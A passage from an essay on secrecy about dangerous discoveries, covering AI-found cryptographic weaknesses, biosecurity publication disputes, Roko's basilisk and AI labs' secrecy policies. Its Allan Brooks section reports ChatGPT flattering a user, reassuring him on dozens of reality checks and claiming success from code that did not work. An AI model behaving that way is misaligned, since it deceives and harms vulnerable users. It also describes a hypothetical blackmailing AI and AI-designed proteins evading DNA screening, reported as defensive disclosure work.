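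Anthropic had published other findings in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and an improved attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code for a few hours on a weaker version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to verify, because even if a computer checks a formal proof, human experts may still need to make sure that the theorem expresses the intended claim.

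Only a small circle of people can make either kind of check on the December findings. The agencies' confirmation is valuable, and both governments have skilled cryptographers. But the public must trust their judgment about how serious the weaknesses are, whereas it can compare the views of several independent groups on the lattice papers.

Anthropic sensibly publishes results that threaten no system in use and withholds those that might. But when it does this consistently, outsiders can learn something from its silence. LBC's *'Do not ignore this'* reports that some cryptographers took the NSA's announcement on December 2 as a sign of undisclosed discoveries. Like Flerov, they inferred secret work from what officials left out, and the companies confirmed it within days. Researchers elsewhere now know that there is something to find, but they don't know where to look for it.

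### What two finds in a few months suggest

The companies say they made their discoveries "in recent months," but they do not say whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, the chance that others will soon find them is probably high. Suppose the second company found the same weakness within six months of the first. That would happen only 1.5 percent of the time if the rediscovery rate were 3 percent a year, but 29 percent if the rate were 50 percent a year. Someone who had thought these two rates equally likely should then give the higher one a probability of about 95 percent.

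If the companies found different weaknesses, neither has shown that anyone can repeat the other's discovery. But finding different weaknesses would suggest that there are more to find, because the two searches would probably have overlapped if there were only a few. Defenders have reason to hurry whether the companies found the same weaknesses or different ones.

This evidence applies mainly to rivals with similar tools. Both companies were testing very capable models for the same kind of ability, so a university mathematician without such a model might need much longer. The companies warn that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. The delay may therefore depend on how soon another group has a comparable model and decides to look.

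Defenders need the secret to last until they have replaced the vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, with critical ones done earlier. Britain's timetable, which has not changed, asks organizations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. The chance that nobody else finds the weaknesses before then depends heavily on the rediscovery rate, which nobody knows:

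| Illustrative rediscovery rate | Still unfound by mid-2027 | Still unfound at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 94% | 66% |
| 50% a year | 67% | 6% |
| 80% a year | 39% | 0.2% |

Britain's schedule would be a modest gamble at the average rate for the older cryptographic secrets, roughly 14 percent a year, but a poor one at the rates some software maintainers now see. Whitehouse reports that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic, but the remaining systems may be the hardest to replace.

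Some information is at risk even if defenders upgrade their encryption in time. According to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decode later. New encryption cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. Keeping a code-breaking discovery secret helps protect those messages only if it stays secret until their contents no longer matter.

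Outsiders still do not know which algorithms are affected, how much computing power an attack would take, whether it would require a quantum computer, or whether anyone found the weaknesses earlier. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but he can speak only for what Britain and its allies know and are willing to admit. GCHQ hid its invention of public-key cryptography for more than 27 years, and another country's agency could be hiding its knowledge of these weaknesses now.

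## Expert review: biology papers judged too dangerous to publish

The physicists and cryptographers who kept discoveries secret mostly judged the danger themselves or left that judgment to the agencies they worked for. In biology, outside experts have sometimes reviewed a paper before publication, and some of these reviews left a public record of the experts' fears and votes. A discoverer who is alarmed but doubts their own judgment would naturally consult such experts, so it matters how often the experts have been right.

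Reviewers have to judge both what a discovery does, such as whether a virus spreads or a drug works against a toxin, and what a hostile reader would do with the paper. Later experiments can check the first judgment, but the second is much harder to check.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people and hardly ever spreads between them, but more than half of patients with confirmed infections had died. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, told a conference that his team had altered the virus so that it could spread among mammals. He called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make," according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had reached the same general conclusion with a different kind of experiment. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*,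 and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

In *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014) describes how the manuscripts reached White House security staff, whose concerns led the government to consult the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Ehrlich, a retired judge, served on this expert committee. The board could only make recommendations, but its members had security clearances and could hear secret briefings.

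In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. All 23 members voted for this, according to Holtcamp's *One Study, Two Paths* (2012). In a joint article, reprinted in National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they said they had found a risk of "unusually high magnitude" that outweighed the benefits of full publication, and they called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences. In 2005 the same board had recommended open publication of papers on reconstructing the 1918 pandemic flu virus, as NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) notes.

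Withholding the details could also do harm. Health officials wanted to watch wild bird flu for signs that it was becoming more contagious, and the papers might tell them what to look for. Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the adversaries, since secrecy meant to keep people from misusing the virus also keeps useful knowledge from those who track it in the wild.

The journals would consider leaving the details out only if the government found a way to give them to scientists who needed them. Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers paused such experiments for 60 days. Epstein (2025) reports in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the pause eventually lasted a year. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva disagreed with the board. Afterward, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries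 called for full publication.

### How the board changed its mind

The board met again in late March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side:

| Question | Majority | Minority, on Fouchier's paper |
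|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse the work soon? | Probably not, because the altered viruses did not seem both highly lethal and able to spread through the air | Yes, because Fouchier's virus seemed to be both |
| Would the details help people track wild flu? | They might improve surveillance and vaccine planning | Not soon, and they might distract from changes that matter more in nature |
| How important was international cooperation? | Withholding the details could damage it | It was important, but the benefits of publishing would probably be slow to arrive |

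The members disagreed even about the first question, which was partly a factual one about a finished experiment. One of the papers' authors had explained that the altered virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into their airways, and that ferrets that caught it through the air survived. Although the members could question the authors in person, six members still concluded that Fouchier's virus was highly dangerous.

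Practical problems also influenced the decision. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that there was no good international system for sending the details to people who needed them and that "no agency was willing to take it on." Without the arrangement it had recommended in December, the board had to choose between publishing the details and keeping them from defenders as well as attackers.

Another member, Michael Osterholm, thought officials had steered the result. In a leaked letter, he wrote that the March meeting "was designed to produce the outcome that occurred," according to CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). (Osterholm directed the center that publishes CIDRAP News.) He complained that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research and would be affected by the board's decision, and that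 no one involved in frontline flu surveillance had spoken about whether the details would help. Amy Patterson of the National Institutes of Health denied the charge. She said members had received the draft agenda a week beforehand and her office had found no comments on it from Osterholm, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*.

No one can know whether different speakers would have changed the vote. Osterholm's point about conflicts of interest is convincing even if nobody intended a particular outcome. Ehrlich later proposed an independent commission that would give the agency that had funded a project only a limited say, because the agency has a stake in promoting publication.

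The two votes also suggest that a panel's unanimous verdict deserves less weight than the same number of independent judgments. The 23 members had all read the same two manuscripts and discussed them together for hundreds of hours, so anything missing from the manuscripts could mislead them all. In its later report, the NSABB wrote that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments."

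Both papers appeared in 2012. There is no public record of anyone misusing them, and it is unclear how much they have helped surveillance. The clearest result was earlier review. In March 2012 the government began requiring agencies to look for such risks before funding a project, and Epstein notes that this policy would have covered the bird flu work. By the time a manuscript reaches a journal, many people have seen it, and the authors have good reason to want it published.

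### A new toxin and an old antitoxin

In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism, in a sample from a baby in California. Doctors treat botulism with antitoxins, but in tests on mice, none of the antitoxins for the seven known types (A to G) worked against the new one, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*. The researchers feared that someone could use its genetic sequence to make a poison with no treatment, so they asked to publish without the sequence. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed because no antitoxin yet existed.

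The reason for secrecy was therefore a specific claim that other laboratories could test, but only if they had the bacterial strain. The public radio station KRCU (2014) reported that until they had it, no one could confirm that the toxin was new or work out how to protect the public. When other scientists finally obtained the strain, they found that the toxin was a natural hybrid of two known types, A and F. The existing type A antitoxin neutralized it. One of these scientists told CIDRAP that the result made the sequence less risky to release, and the group published it.

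*Is the scare of the new botulinum serotype over?* (2016) says the toxin had by then been confirmed as a hybrid, but scientists still disagreed about whether to call it a new type. The name mattered much less than whether antitoxin worked against the toxin.

This is the clearest false alarm among these cases. The toxin was real and deadly, but it lacked the feature that had justified the secrecy. Withholding the information also limited how many groups could develop a treatment, which would have been a serious loss if the original claim had been correct. Lewis and colleagues add that the worst plausible outcome was a new weapon of terror, not a global catastrophe, because even states have found toxins hard to spread widely. They think at least limited disclosure might have been better.

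The researchers' caution was reasonable given what they believed. They would have lost little by sending the strain in confidence to a qualified laboratory before the journal decided. This would have kept the sequence from the public while the laboratory checked the claim about treatment.

### Poxviruses and what capable people already knew

Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people before vaccination eradicated it. Only two official stocks remain, in Russia and the United States, so one concern is that research on related viruses might help someone bring smallpox back or make it worse.

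The first major dispute began in 2001, when Australian scientists trying to control mouse populations reported that their altered version of mousepox, a relative of smallpox, unexpectedly killed even vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone could alter smallpox in the same way. The Australian government thought publishing was safer, partly because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realizing the danger. Another team at the same institution argued that the result was predictable and that nobody should have done the experiment. Holtcamp points out that neither the scientists nor the journal's editors had access to classified information about the spread of smallpox, so they could not fully assess the danger.

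Lewis and colleagues report that some experts thought the paper helped defenders by showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough and by prompting work on drugs against smallpox. Lewis and colleagues still set a higher bar for disclosing this finding than for the botulinum sequence, because the worst outcome was far worse and the finding gave an attacker more of what they would need.

The next dispute was over horsepox, a harmless relative of smallpox that nobody had seen in nature for decades. Researchers at the University of Alberta, working with a pharmaceutical company, assembled the virus from DNA they had ordered commercially. *Science* reported the work in July 2017. *Critics see only risks, no benefits in horsepox paper* (Kupferschmidt, 2018) describes the fear that the work might give terrorists a recipe for smallpox. Several people wrote to journals urging them not to publish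 it. ScienceAlert reports that two journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it, including its methods, in January 2018.

CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy* reports that the researchers argued current technology clearly made such work possible. They also thought the virus might lead to a better smallpox vaccine. The biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz replied that nobody needed a new vaccine made this way. In Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018), he argued that the techniques applied directly to smallpox and that the work had crossed a red line.

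Both sides may have been right about different readers. A well-equipped government laboratory probably learned little, since its scientists could already have judged the project feasible. A less skilled group could have learned more, both from the methods and from seeing that the attempt had succeeded. The researchers' defense also has a weakness, because proving that the work was possible was necessary only if some competent people doubted it, and the paper would have told those people something new.

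No later event has settled the argument. Nobody is known to have recreated smallpox, but that fits either side's account. The case exposed a gap in American oversight. As NTI's *Risky Business* explains, the rules did not cover research that was privately funded or done abroad, and horsepox was not on the list of regulated viruses. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* responded to the case by proposing that scientists submit their plans for peer review early, before they have a dangerous result.

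### What al-Qaeda learned from warnings

Arguing publicly over a paper can itself create an attention hazard, and Lewis and colleagues add that it may reward scientists who want notoriety.

The best-known evidence that public alarm about a weapon can attract people who would misuse it is a letter from al-Qaeda. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's second-in-command, wrote to its military commander, Mohammed Atef, about chemical and biological weapons. The Wall Street Journal later recovered the letter from an al-Qaeda computer in Afghanistan. According to a passage from a book by Peter Bergen, reproduced on the website 911plus, Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed such weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them." The enemy had done this, he explained, by saying again and again how worried it was that people could make them simply, from materials that were easy to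 get.

This is good evidence that Western warnings caught the interest of at least one senior leader. Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, so he had less reason to exaggerate than in a public threat. He had noticed officials saying that the weapons were easy to make, and he did not credit any scientific paper.

But the letter does not show that al-Qaeda would otherwise have ignored these weapons. A Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the attack made news worldwide. Zawahiri may also have exaggerated the subject's neglect to persuade Atef to support a new program. Harmouch (2025) describes a religious motive: Osama bin Laden called pursuing such weapons a "Muslim religious duty." A group with that belief might have reached the same idea without hearing any warnings about the weapons.

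According to Holtcamp, al-Qaeda apparently tried to acquire the means to make a biological weapon in the early 2000s and failed. Aum Shinrikyo also failed when it tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin. The officials who called these weapons easy to make may therefore have been wrong as well as unwise. The letter also has no information about how much the same warnings helped defenders, so it cannot show whether they did more harm than good.

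Lewis and colleagues give the older example of Japan, which began a biological weapons program after Western powers renounced such weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, because it took this as a sign that they thought the weapons useful. A government can hardly ban a weapon without mentioning it, but officials who warn about one don't have to say that it is easy to make.

### Mirror life: a warning before the danger exists

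In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror life, a danger that did not exist yet. They accepted the risk that their warning would draw attention to it. Some of them had previously worked toward creating it.

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins and its DNA each from only one form, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) explains the fear that it could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

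Secrecy would have worked badly against this danger, because the people most likely to create mirror bacteria first were well-meaning scientists who needed to know why they should stop. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay supporting the warning, argues that people can avoid the threat only if they all know about it. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* calls secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing," because the materials and skills are spread around the world and rival countries would distrust one another. In 1939, by contrast, Szilard wanted secrecy, and he asked physicists to stay quiet about research that several of them were about to publish.

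Anyone who might want such a weapon could also learn about it from the warning. That risk is small while almost no one can do the work, but the article will still be in print when the techniques become easier. According to BBC Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built several of the parts.

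So far the policy response has been largely advice and funding rules. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders not to create mirror bacteria. In February 2026 the World Health Organization published guidance for the public, *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). According to Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), the United States banned federal funding in July 2026 for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, and a footnote extends the ban to creating mirror organisms. Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of such research, says the ban also covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

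The American policy relies less on lists of named pathogens than earlier policies did, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). That closes one gap the horsepox work revealed. But a ban on federal funding does not stop a private company or a foreign government from paying for the research.

Epstein describes a principle from a 2013 American policy that would fit mirror life well. It allowed funding for an enhanced flu virus only if such a virus could also arise in nature. Otherwise, scientists would create a danger that might never arise without them, and their research would protect people mainly against that danger. The 2024 federal policy omitted this principle, and Epstein considers the omission a serious weakness.

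Nobody can confirm the scientists' worst fears about mirror life without making the organism, so their predictions are even harder to check than those about bird flu. Their warning is nonetheless more credible, because some of them were arguing against their own projects, whereas the advisers Osterholm criticized stood to benefit if the bird flu research continued.

### DNA screening and tiered access

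Many companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders against known dangerous sequences before filling them. In October 2025, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that their genetic sequences looked unfamiliar, and that some screening programs missed them. The team designed the proteins on computers but did not make them, so it could not say how many would still have been harmful.

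The team borrowed the practice of coordinated disclosure from software security. Before publishing the result in *Science*, it told the makers of the screening programs and helped them develop fixes, which improved detection but did not catch every redesigned sequence. The most sensitive data and code are available through a nonprofit organization that checks who is asking and why, with stricter conditions for more dangerous material.

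This arrangement is close to what the NSABB wanted for the bird flu papers. It was easier to set up for the screening data because an organization was willing to run it and the main users were a fairly small number of screening specialists. Bird flu data would have had to reach health agencies and laboratories in many countries. Screening programs can also be updated quickly, whereas a vaccine takes much longer.

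Other groups want to extend the method. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose setting the conditions for using an AI tool according to its risk. They argue that managed access would also make it easier to oversee how people use the tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses this framework together with a similar proposal for biological data.

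Tiered access does little about the idea hazard, since anyone who reads the published paper learns that AI tools can defeat some screening programs. A capable reader might repeat the work without the restricted files, and an approved user could leak them. Tiered access therefore protects most when the details would take an attacker a long time to reproduce and defenders use that time to install fixes.

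### How reliable the experts have been

Experts who first suspect that research is dangerous often change their minds after a closer look. Holtcamp describes a review of 734 research documents from 2004 to 2008. An initial screening flagged 1.6 percent, or about 12, as possibly of serious concern, but after examining them in more detail, the reviewers decided that none had produced data or products that someone could readily use to harm the public. This resembles the botulinum case, except that these reviewers had what they needed to correct their first judgment.

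The bird flu board also lowered its estimate of the danger once it had more information. But overestimates are easier to discover than underestimates. Other scientists can show that a toxin has an antidote, while the danger of a paper that nobody flagged may become obvious only after someone misuses it. In 1943 Arthur Galston, a botany student, published a thesis on chemicals that hasten flowering. Military researchers later used his findings to develop Agent Orange, a defoliant that caused lasting health problems after the Vietnam War. Holtcamp doubts that a modern review would have flagged the thesis, because it did not discuss military uses.

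Specialists have therefore been most useful on narrow questions they can test. They have been worse at predicting misuse, which depends on who the adversaries are and what they can already do. Biologists rarely have training in security, and security officials may not make up for that. Osterholm said the classified briefing given to the bird flu board was one of the most incomplete he had ever heard.

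The absence of attacks is weak evidence of who was right. Suppose publishing a result would bring a 1 percent chance of an attack within ten years. Withholding it would cut that chance to 0.1 percent if secrecy works and leave it at 1 percent if it doesn't. Someone who starts out 50 percent confident that secrecy works, and then sees ten years without an attack after the result is withheld, should raise their confidence to only 50.2 percent, because an attack was unlikely either way.

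The mousepox, bird flu and horsepox papers all appeared in full or nearly so, as did a 2005 analysis of how terrorists might poison the milk supply, which American health officials had asked the journal not to publish. No known attack has drawn on any of the four. That is reassuring, but it does not prove that the critics were wrong. If each publication had carried an independent 5 percent chance of leading to a disaster, the probability of no disaster would still have been 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent.

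A discoverer will therefore learn more by asking experts to test the claim that makes the idea frightening than by asking them whether to publish. In the botulinum case, the frightening claim, that no antitoxin worked, was false.

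## Reports from people and groups who believed they held a dangerous idea

Someone without a laboratory, a government contact or a review board usually has to judge a frightening idea alone. The main records of these judgments are personal accounts, forum threads and the policies of a few AI research groups.

Most of the ideas in these records turned out to be false, old or harmless, but we can infer little from that about how often such beliefs are correct. Suppose 1,000 people each think they hold a dangerous idea, and 100 of them are right. If those 100 stay silent for good, and one in twenty of the others eventually tells the story, the public will hear 45 accounts, all false alarms. If none of the 1,000 had been right, it would hear 50. Governments sometimes open their archives, which is how historians know that Szilard's secret was real, but individuals seldom do. Personal accounts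 are more useful for learning how people come to hold such a belief and why they fail to check it.

### Allan Brooks and the broken encryption

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lived outside Toronto, watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and asked ChatGPT to explain the number. Nine days later he was warning governments that he could break the encryption that protects banks. The New York Times studied his whole conversation with the chatbot, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints its report. Brooks spent about 300 hours on the conversation over 21 days, or some 14 hours a day. (Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, counts 19 days.)

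Brooks began by remarking that mathematics seemed too flat for a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT praised the idea and developed it into a theory called chronoarithmics, in which numbers change over time. Brooks had not finished high school and had doubts from the start. On the first night he asked whether he sounded delusional. Over the three weeks he asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

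Brooks also wanted proof. ChatGPT wrote real programs to attack encryption and reported success even though they made little progress. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom the Times consulted, said language models often cheat when someone asks them for code to verify a claim. He also noticed that the theory mixed the technical meanings of terms with looser ones. Brooks had no training in computer science and could not tell a real result from an invented one.

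Until then Brooks had mostly been asking whether the theory worked. The supposed success made it look like an emergency, and he began warning people. On May 15 he wrote to the NSA, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other bodies, and he messaged cryptographers on LinkedIn. ChatGPT drafted the warnings. One expert replied. The Times describes a mathematician at an American federal agency who asked for proof, while Milton describes a cryptographer who sent puzzles for Brooks to solve with his method and then stopped answering.

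Brooks needed that kind of test. A claim to break encryption is unusually easy to check, because a stranger can encrypt a short message and ask the claimant to read it. Nobody has to decide first how dangerous a working method would be. But ChatGPT told Brooks that other people weren't answering because his findings were so serious, and that a security agency was probably watching him. He told a friend to forget everything he had said, and started looking through the curtains for a black van before going out.

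The silence was evidence against Brooks's report. Suppose a recipient would answer 30 percent of genuine reports and 2 percent of false ones. Silence from one recipient should then lower the odds that the report is genuine by a little over a quarter, and silence from ten, if they decide independently, should cut the odds to about a twenty-ninth of what they were. Flerov correctly read silence as a sign of secret work, but he had seen well-known physicists stop publishing, while Brooks had only seen strangers fail to answer his messages.

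Brooks's 50 reality checks were worth little more than one, because he put them all to ChatGPT, which had helped create the theory. Four old friends were enthusiastic about it, and when his brother told him to snap out of it, Brooks dismissed the warning with ChatGPT's help.

The second time Brooks consulted Google's chatbot, Gemini, it convinced him that his theory was false. The first time, Gemini had replied that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory were viable. On May 24, after dozens of researchers had ignored another of his supposed discoveries, he opened a new chat, described the theory as a hypothetical case and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real near zero. Brooks then copied replies between Gemini and ChatGPT for half an hour, until ChatGPT conceded that the work was fictional.

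The Times attributes Gemini's skepticism to its not having been through weeks of earlier conversation. Milton's account suggests that the wording mattered too, because Brooks realized that his first questions to Gemini had been leading. When the Times gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude parts of the original conversation and asked each for the next reply, both responded much as ChatGPT had. A chatbot can therefore be a useful critic of an idea, but the person asking should start a new conversation, describe the idea without enthusiasm and ask for the most likely mistake.

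A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic. People without any illness make some of the same mistakes, such as consulting sympathetic friends and finding reasons why an expert has not written back.

### How often chatbots encourage such beliefs

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, ran the company's safety tools on more than 200 messages from one of Brooks's conversations. According to Milton, ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him for being unique in 91 percent. Adler examined this conversation because it had gone so badly, so we can't infer from these figures what happens to a typical user.

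Researchers from several American universities ran a more controlled test in 2025, giving chatbots messages that showed symptoms of mental illness. One message came from an imaginary user who believed they were dead. GPT-4o, the version of ChatGPT that Brooks had used, suggested in only 45 percent of its replies that the user was alive, and several of Meta's models did worse. But a claim to be dead is obviously false, and a chatbot that corrects it might still accept a less obvious error, such as a flawed new theory of numbers.

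OpenAI says it has since reduced improper responses to users in mental distress by 65 to 80 percent. Someone excited about a discovery may show no distress, and ChatGPT did not recognize any in Brooks until he complained about his mental health after the belief had collapsed. A support group he helps run had more than 200 members by January 2026, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many people talk to chatbots about grand ideas.

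Another member of the group, Joe Alary, believed for five months that he was close to a unified theory of physics and spent more than $25,000 on computing equipment. He stopped believing this after programmers he hired opened his files and found a few blocks of meaningless code. Like Brooks, he had worked hard for a long time before anyone competent looked at his work.

### A "dangerous thought" told in private

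In 2014, someone started a thread titled "I may have just had a dangerous thought" on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. They did not reveal the idea, which they considered safe for an individual to know but not for people in general. They were unsure whether any protocol existed for this, and tried a much easier way to check the idea by asking for someone to discuss it with privately.

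At least two readers who heard the idea said it was not at all dangerous. One still praised the author for being careful. The other thought the idea was not very original or interesting, but advised against posting it because outsiders might mock the site.

This is close to Critch's advice to start with a few trusted people, and it took only some private messages. But two readers from the same site may share a blind spot, and because the idea stayed private, nobody else could check their verdict.

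Years later, someone else asked LessWrong users what to do with a disturbing theory about consciousness and AI. One reader recommended finding a person who rejects the assumptions that make the theory frightening and so could hear it safely, but admitted that such a person might also dismiss it too quickly. A moderator thought that people who ask this question have probably not found anything dangerous enough to justify taking up someone's time. Dissatisfied with that answer, the moderator proposed that someone build a chatbot to look for common errors. Brooks's experience suggests that such a chatbot would need careful design.

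### Roko's basilisk

The best-known attempt to suppress such an idea also took place on LessWrong. In July 2010 a user called Roko argued that a powerful future AI might torture people who had thought about it in advance but had not helped to create it, because foreseeing the punishment would give people a reason to help. Hearing the argument therefore seemed to put a person at risk, and it became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. LessWrong's *Roko’s basilisk* explains that Roko meant the argument as a reason never to build such an AI.

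In ordinary decision theory, the AI has no reason to carry out the threat, since punishing people later cannot change what they did before. Some newer theories, including one by Yudkowsky, who founded the site, also take account of choices that are linked without one causing the other. If a person can predict exactly how an AI will behave, the AI's policy can in a sense influence the person before the AI exists. Under such theories, two parties can cooperate without contact, and Roko thought blackmail would also be possible.

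Most commenters rejected the argument because, once the AI existed, torturing anyone would only waste its resources. Yudkowsky later added that the AI would do better if people believed the threat without its carrying the threat out, and that nobody on Earth knew enough about a future AI to be blackmailed this way.

He had nevertheless reacted furiously at the time. He called Roko an idiot in a public comment, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. He explained in the comment that he wanted to spare readers nightmares, which Roko said one person had already suffered, and to avoid giving any future AI a motive to carry out such a threat.

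Yudkowsky later wrote that he had never believed Roko's version worked, but had feared that somebody might find a variant that did. He thought knowing the idea could not benefit anyone, so he saw no reason to take even a small risk. He was also shocked that a person who thought he had found such a harmful idea would immediately publish it.

That reasoning is sound only if suppression has no downsides and does not spread the idea. In this case the ban made the idea famous. Other websites, especially RationalWiki, became the main source of information about it, and by 2014 it had appeared in the webcomic *xkcd* and the magazine *Slate*. LessWrong members could not explain on their own site that most of them thought the argument was wrong. Outsiders concluded from the ban that members believed it.

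The episode is better evidence against suppressing an idea publicly than against suppressing it at all. If Yudkowsky had removed the post without comment, few people might have noticed. A commenter in a later discussion observed that we hear about censorship mainly when it fails. The commenter claimed that an automatic filter on one of Reddit's largest forums had removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before users found out. LessWrong's own account of the episode warns against drawing strong conclusions from one unusual incident.

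The ban also delayed the most useful response, a clear explanation of why the argument fails. Even in 2014 Yudkowsky was reluctant to describe its flaws, in case someone worked out how to repair them. But a public refutation was probably the best protection, because the argument was already famous and mainly frightened people. His fear makes sense for a weapon design that is one step from working.

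### MIRI's closed research

Some AI safety groups have made secrecy a standing policy. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky helped to found, announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it specifically decided to release them. Its executive director, Nate Soares, explained the change in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018).

Danger was only one of his reasons. He also thought that MIRI's half-formed ideas were of little use to other researchers, and that his staff would work faster if they didn't have to write for an audience. The danger was that MIRI hoped to find basic principles for building AI that people could safely direct, and these principles might also help others build powerful AI that was unsafe.

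Soares used two comparisons to show why MIRI could not tell in advance whether its discoveries would be safe to share. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation. It makes computing more reliable but no faster, so a discovery like that would be safe to share widely. Probability theory does not by itself let a computer recognize a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning systems that can. Soares thought this uncertainty called for caution and possibly very long delays.

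He also reported that researchers avoided whole lines of thought when they feared the results might be dangerous to publish. At closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, they felt able to think more freely. This is an argument for private discussion, although the only evidence is the participants' own accounts. Retreats can also be productive for reasons other than secrecy. MIRI later wrote that much of the energy at small research retreats presumably comes from their novelty and fixed length.

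Soares conceded that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders studying the same problems. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the experiment would at least produce data on what happens when a research group adopts such a policy.

Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the non-public project he had been most excited about had "largely failed," and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. He did not mention secrecy as a possible cause. MIRI quoted this assessment in its 2024 strategy update.

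The research would have been dangerous mainly if it had succeeded, so its failure left the fear behind the policy untested. Secrecy may have contributed to the failure, since outside critics might have found a flaw in the theory sooner. But ambitious work on foundations often fails in public too, and nobody ran the same project openly for comparison. Clark's experiment produced less data than he had hoped. A clearer drawback of the silence is that a researcher who now has the same idea may find no record that MIRI tried it, and may assume that nobody has.

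### Conjecture's rules for secrets

In July 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, a detailed set of rules for information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The policy sets three levels of disclosure. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. Private information may be shared with certain groups, such as a trusted partner organization, and anyone may see the rest.

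Some of the rules deal with attention hazards. Employees must not reveal that the company uses, or is even interested in, a known technique for training AI faster, because this could lead others to it.

The policy justifies its lists with a calculation. If each of 30 employees independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping every secret, the probability that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent. At 99 percent each it is 74 percent, and at 90 percent only 4 percent. With a list of five people at 95 percent each, it is 77 percent. This is a good argument for telling few people, but a short list also means that fewer people might notice a mistake.

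Conjecture's rules make it much easier to declare a project secret than to publish one. Any new technical project that could conceivably advance AI starts as a secret by default. Anyone may ask for a project to be secret, and the coordinator who oversees secrets must justify any refusal. Publishing a private project requires the agreement of every member and of a strong majority of trusted outsiders, so any one member can block a good publication.

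The company built in some safeguards. The rules apply to senior leaders, who can lose their jobs for a deliberate leak like anyone else, and they do not cover information that is merely embarrassing. Employees asked directly must admit that they are withholding something and explain why. The whole company reviews the policy every quarter, but no rule sets a date for reconsidering whether a particular secret still needs protection.

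The policy acknowledges that secrecy has a drawback. It estimates that 99 percent of ideas are food for thought rather than solutions, and that their whole value comes from being shared. If that estimate is even roughly right, a rule that makes projects secret by default will hide many harmless ideas for each dangerous one.

### Millidge on what the secrets contained

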